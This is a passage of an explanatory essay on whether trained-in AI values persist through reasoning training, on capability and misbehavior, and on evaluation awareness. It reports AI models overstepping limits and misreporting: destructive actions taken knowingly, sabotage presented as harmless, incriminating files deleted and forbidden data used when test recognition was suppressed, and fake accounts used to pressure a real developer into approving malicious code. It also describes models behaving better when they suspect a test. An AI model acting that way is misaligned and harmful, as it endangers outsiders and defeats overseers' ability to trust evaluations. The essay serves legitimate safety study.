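The studies agree fairly well on multiple-choice questions close to the documents, which is where they overlap. OpenAI's agentic results do not contradict Tice and colleagues, who had none because their models were too weak to use tools or work through long tasks. Tice and colleagues also did not try reasoning training and left open whether their effect would last through it.

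The amount of training data could be another reason. Tice and colleagues trained their main models on about 5.5 billion tokens of synthetic documents, 16 times OpenAI's 340 million. But when they added only about 500 million tokens near the end of pretraining, the finished assistant still chose the bad option only 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when the documents were included throughout. So 340 million tokens isn't obviously too few, unless a larger model needs more.

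*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) describes the evidence on durability as mixed. It contrasts OpenAI's result with Anthropic's finding that the benefits of training on documents about Claude's constitution, as measured in agentic tests, could persist through later reinforcement learning. Anthropic's documents described the model's own intended character, whereas OpenAI's described fictional AIs with names such as Astra and Quill. A model may more readily treat such stories as facts about other AIs.

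OpenAI's results could therefore mean either that reasoning training erased a broad value or that the documents produced only a narrow one to begin with. The second reading fits shard theory better, since the effect was largest on questions that resembled the documents and shrank as the questions became less similar to them.

### What training for skill does to safety

*ThinkSafe* (2026), which proposes a way to restore safety to reasoning models, warns that reasoning training can undo a model's existing safety training. It cites earlier work in which models that reasoned better tended to be less safe. This correlation is weak evidence that reasoning training was the cause, because the models may also have differed in their safety training.

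*Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers improved reasoning while maintaining or improving results on five sets of adversarial safety tests. The paper says that other common training methods, such as imitating example answers, tend to erode safety even when the examples are harmless.

Its explanation depends partly on a limit on how far training may move the model's responses from where they started. A standard inequality shows why such a limit helps. If *p* is the probability of a harmful response to some prompt before training and *p′* the probability afterwards, then

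|p′ − p| ≤ √(D/2),

where *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the model's distribution of responses to that prompt has changed. If *D* is 0.02, the probability of harm can rise by at most 10 percentage points. But developers normally impose the limit on the prompts they train with. A small change in how a model answers algebra problems guarantees nothing about how it will respond to a company's email, which is where the question about contextual values arises.

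OpenAI's experiment is a cleaner test than most comparisons because its reasoning training included no safety training. As that training went on, all three copies improved on every chat test except blackmail. Making a model more capable evidently doesn't have to make it behave worse, and sometimes its behavior improves too.

The risk is greater when the tasks reward misconduct, as in Anthropic's earlier study of models that learned to cheat for reward. Geodesic Research, the nonprofit behind *Alignment Pretraining*, now thinks that reinforcement learning on long tasks may be the most critical source of misalignment, and that this misalignment may be hard to remove afterwards. It is looking for early training whose effects can last through that reinforcement learning.

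A value can also lose influence without weakening. In the toy model's familiar setting, the assistant reports its error 88% of the time. Suppose months of reward for finished work triple the strength of its task shard, from 2 to 6, but leave the honesty shard unchanged. Hiding the error then scores 3, the same as reporting it, so the assistant reports it only half the time. In a conversation with no task to finish, the assistant would seem as honest as before.

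### Comparing models of different ability

Models have not behaved steadily better or worse as they have become more capable. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 behaved better than Sonnet 4.6 on most measures but worse than the more capable Opus and Mythos models. But it rated Claude Mythos 5's behavior slightly worse than that of the earlier Mythos Preview. Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and its internal activity indicated that it recognized these actions as transgressions while carrying them out. Of the four failures, this looks like outweighing, because the model does not seem to have lacked understanding.

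Greater ability may also change how models misbehave. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) gave models a work history that included reasoning about sabotage. In 65% of the cases where Mythos Preview continued the sabotage, it reasoned about sabotage but presented its work as harmless. The rate was 5–8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and the institute does not know why Mythos Preview's was higher.

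None of these comparisons isolates the effect of capability. A developer that releases a stronger model has usually changed its alignment training as well, so an improvement may come from better training, and a decline from worse training rather than greater capability. A proper comparison would give models of several sizes the same alignment training. Tice and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that models tend to revert to habits from pretraining, and that this tendency grows with model size and the amount of data. If that holds for the largest models, values added late would be less secure in them, and values present from the start more secure.

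### Recognizing a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is, or may be, in a test. A more capable model can notice subtler signs, such as an implausible coincidence or a user who changes their mind too easily. Alignment training often uses invented dilemmas that resemble these tests. If a model was rewarded for good conduct in situations that looked staged, those signs of staging may have become part of the context that activates the value. The value would then be more reliable in tests than in real use.

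Claude Sonnet 4.5 is the best-studied case. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes 100 invented scenarios that tempted the model to misbehave, for example by destroying evidence against itself. The model misbehaved in none of them, but in more than 80% it said that it seemed to be in a test. The scenarios closely resembled ones from its training.

Anthropic's researchers then suppressed this recognition by altering the model's internal activity, much as the maze researchers subtracted a "cheese vector". They identified 14 directions in that activity associated with ideas such as fiction, fakery or being tested, and inhibited them one at a time. Each change made the model mention tests less often, and some also made it misbehave.

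| Test | Sonnet 4 | Sonnet 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5, recognition suppressed | How often Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented scenarios | about 11% | 0% | up to 8–9% | over 80% |
| Sabotaging research | over 40% | 0% | up to a few percent | 100% |
| Financial crimes | | 0% | 0% | 10% |

As a check, the researchers inhibited ten random features at the same strength in the invented scenarios. None of these inhibitions caused misconduct, so the increase did not come merely from disturbing the network.

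Recognition could account for most of the improvement over Sonnet 4 on the invented scenarios, since suppressing it reversed as much as 9 of the 11 percentage points. It accounts for only a small part of the improvement on research sabotage. The highest figures may overstate the problem, because they come from the most damaging of the 14 directions and most of the others had smaller effects or none. They could also understate it, because the researchers can't be sure they suppressed all of the recognition.

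Two transcripts show different failures. In one, the model could delete incriminating files during a maintenance window when nobody would record it. Normally it refused emphatically. After the researchers inhibited a direction for "being tested", it worked through its routine tasks and deleted the files without commenting on whether it should. This resembles non-activation, though the intervention may also have damaged the model's reasoning. In the other, a company had marked some user data "do not use". After the researchers inhibited a direction for fake content, the model said using the data would violate policy but used it anyway to score better. This looks more like outweighing.

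Anthropic found no evidence that Sonnet 4.5 was trying to deceive anyone. Its researchers suspect that recognizing a test simply makes ethical principles more salient to the model. Most of the extra misconduct consisted of going along with harmful instructions or leading scenarios, not pursuing a hidden goal. This is reassuring about the model's motives, but the tests would still mislead developers who rely on them.

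Sonnet 4.5 also seems to consider whether it is being tested more often than its predecessor, without being much better at telling tests from real situations. In scenarios run by UK AISI, it raised the possibility of a test unprompted 16.6% of the time, compared with 3.5% for Sonnet 4. When the testers asked it directly whether a situation was a test or real, it was about as accurate as earlier models.

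Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Claude Sonnet 4.5* that the model's behavior had not improved mainly because it recognized that it was being tested. It also behaved better on some tests that gave it too little context to tell them from real use. The research sabotage and financial crime results support his argument. The evidence that recognizing tests explains the improvement is stronger for the scenarios most like the training data.

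### How much can a recognized test tell?

Suppose a model misbehaves in none of 100 tests. If the tests are a fair sample of real use, its rate of misconduct in real use is below about 3%, with 95% confidence. But suppose only the tests that it doesn't recognize as tests are informative. If it recognizes 80, the remaining 20 raise the upper limit to about 14%. If it recognizes 96, the limit is about 53%.

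UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This doesn't mean the model believed it was being tested, and the effect on its conduct also depends on how often it has the same suspicion in real work. If it has the suspicion in 90% of that work, a value that the suspicion activates will be active there too, but if it has the suspicion in only 5%, the tests may be weak evidence of how it behaves there.

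A better measure would count the cases in which recognizing a test changes what a model does. Anthropic tried something like this for Mythos 5.2, using another model to judge evidence from Mythos's internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that awareness of a test appeared to shape a real choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. But cheema complains that Anthropic barely estimates whether the awareness made conduct better or worse, or by how much. The Sonnet 4.5 experiments did measure this, but the result could differ for a newer model.

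Anthropic has sometimes decided that a result is too uninformative to publish. The programmer Simon Willison quotes its explanation for leaving out the full results of the blackmail, murder and framing scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5. The model had often said that it recognized the scenarios as tests, and Anthropic expected that in the remaining cases it had recognized them without saying so.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* recommends less emphasis on tests before release and more on gradual release and monitoring models in use. Monitoring real work avoids relying on staged scenarios, but it can reveal a dangerous failure only after the model has had the chance to make it.

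### When a model decides that nobody is real

A model can also stop acting on a value when it thinks it is being tested. If it believes the people in a scenario aren't real, harming them may seem to matter no more than harming characters in a video game. This does no harm if the model is right that no real people are involved.

In July 2026, UK AISI asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had given the model live internet access, as was their standard practice at the time, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in 9 of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organizations. In one of these runs, it used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer to approve malicious code, according to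 XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

The model's reasoning suggests that it simply thought the developer was part of the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation in simulated replications. Mythos 5 again often concluded that its targets were simulated, but gave invalid reasons. It also frequently attacked in situations where it told the researchers, when they asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers showed similar behavior, though less prominently.

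A mistaken belief therefore can't explain all of the attacks. As in the earlier tests with press statements, the model had the knowledge but didn't act on it. Its drive to finish the task may have also led it to favor whatever conclusion removed the objection. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat misconduct as important evidence even when a model describes the situation as a simulation in its reasoning.

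Later models have taken severely harmful actions less often in simulations. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports a rate of about 30% for Mythos 5.1, down from roughly 80% for Mythos 5, and includes Anthropic's caution that the test does not predict real-world behavior. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about why newer models behaved better. Training may have improved, or the models may have been more aware of being tested, and we can't tell which from the lower rate alone.

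### More authority and less supervision

The most direct way to study the effect of power would be to give a model the same task with different levels of authority and supervision and see whether its behavior changes. Evaluation awareness makes this hard to do in a simulation. In one of Anthropic's tests, Sonnet 4.5 had permission to change system settings with no human watching. It listed these facts among its reasons for suspecting a trick, declined to act autonomously and offered to make recommendations instead. Anthropic notes that such arrangements are fairly common in real use. Giving a model more power in a simulation may also make it more suspicious, and any good behavior could come from that suspicion.

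Giving a model real power removes that problem, but its failures then harm people, which is worse. The July 2026 incident is the closest of these cases to a test with real power. It shows that a model with live internet access may use it against outsiders. But all 43 runs had that access, so they don't show how a model's conduct varies with the amount of power it has.

The model's power was also limited. Its plan needed a person to accept the malicious code, and eWeek reports that the person rejected it and that investigators found no real-world harm. The testers could still stop the runs and the developers could still retrain the model, so people could take back any power it had, as has been true of every model tested.
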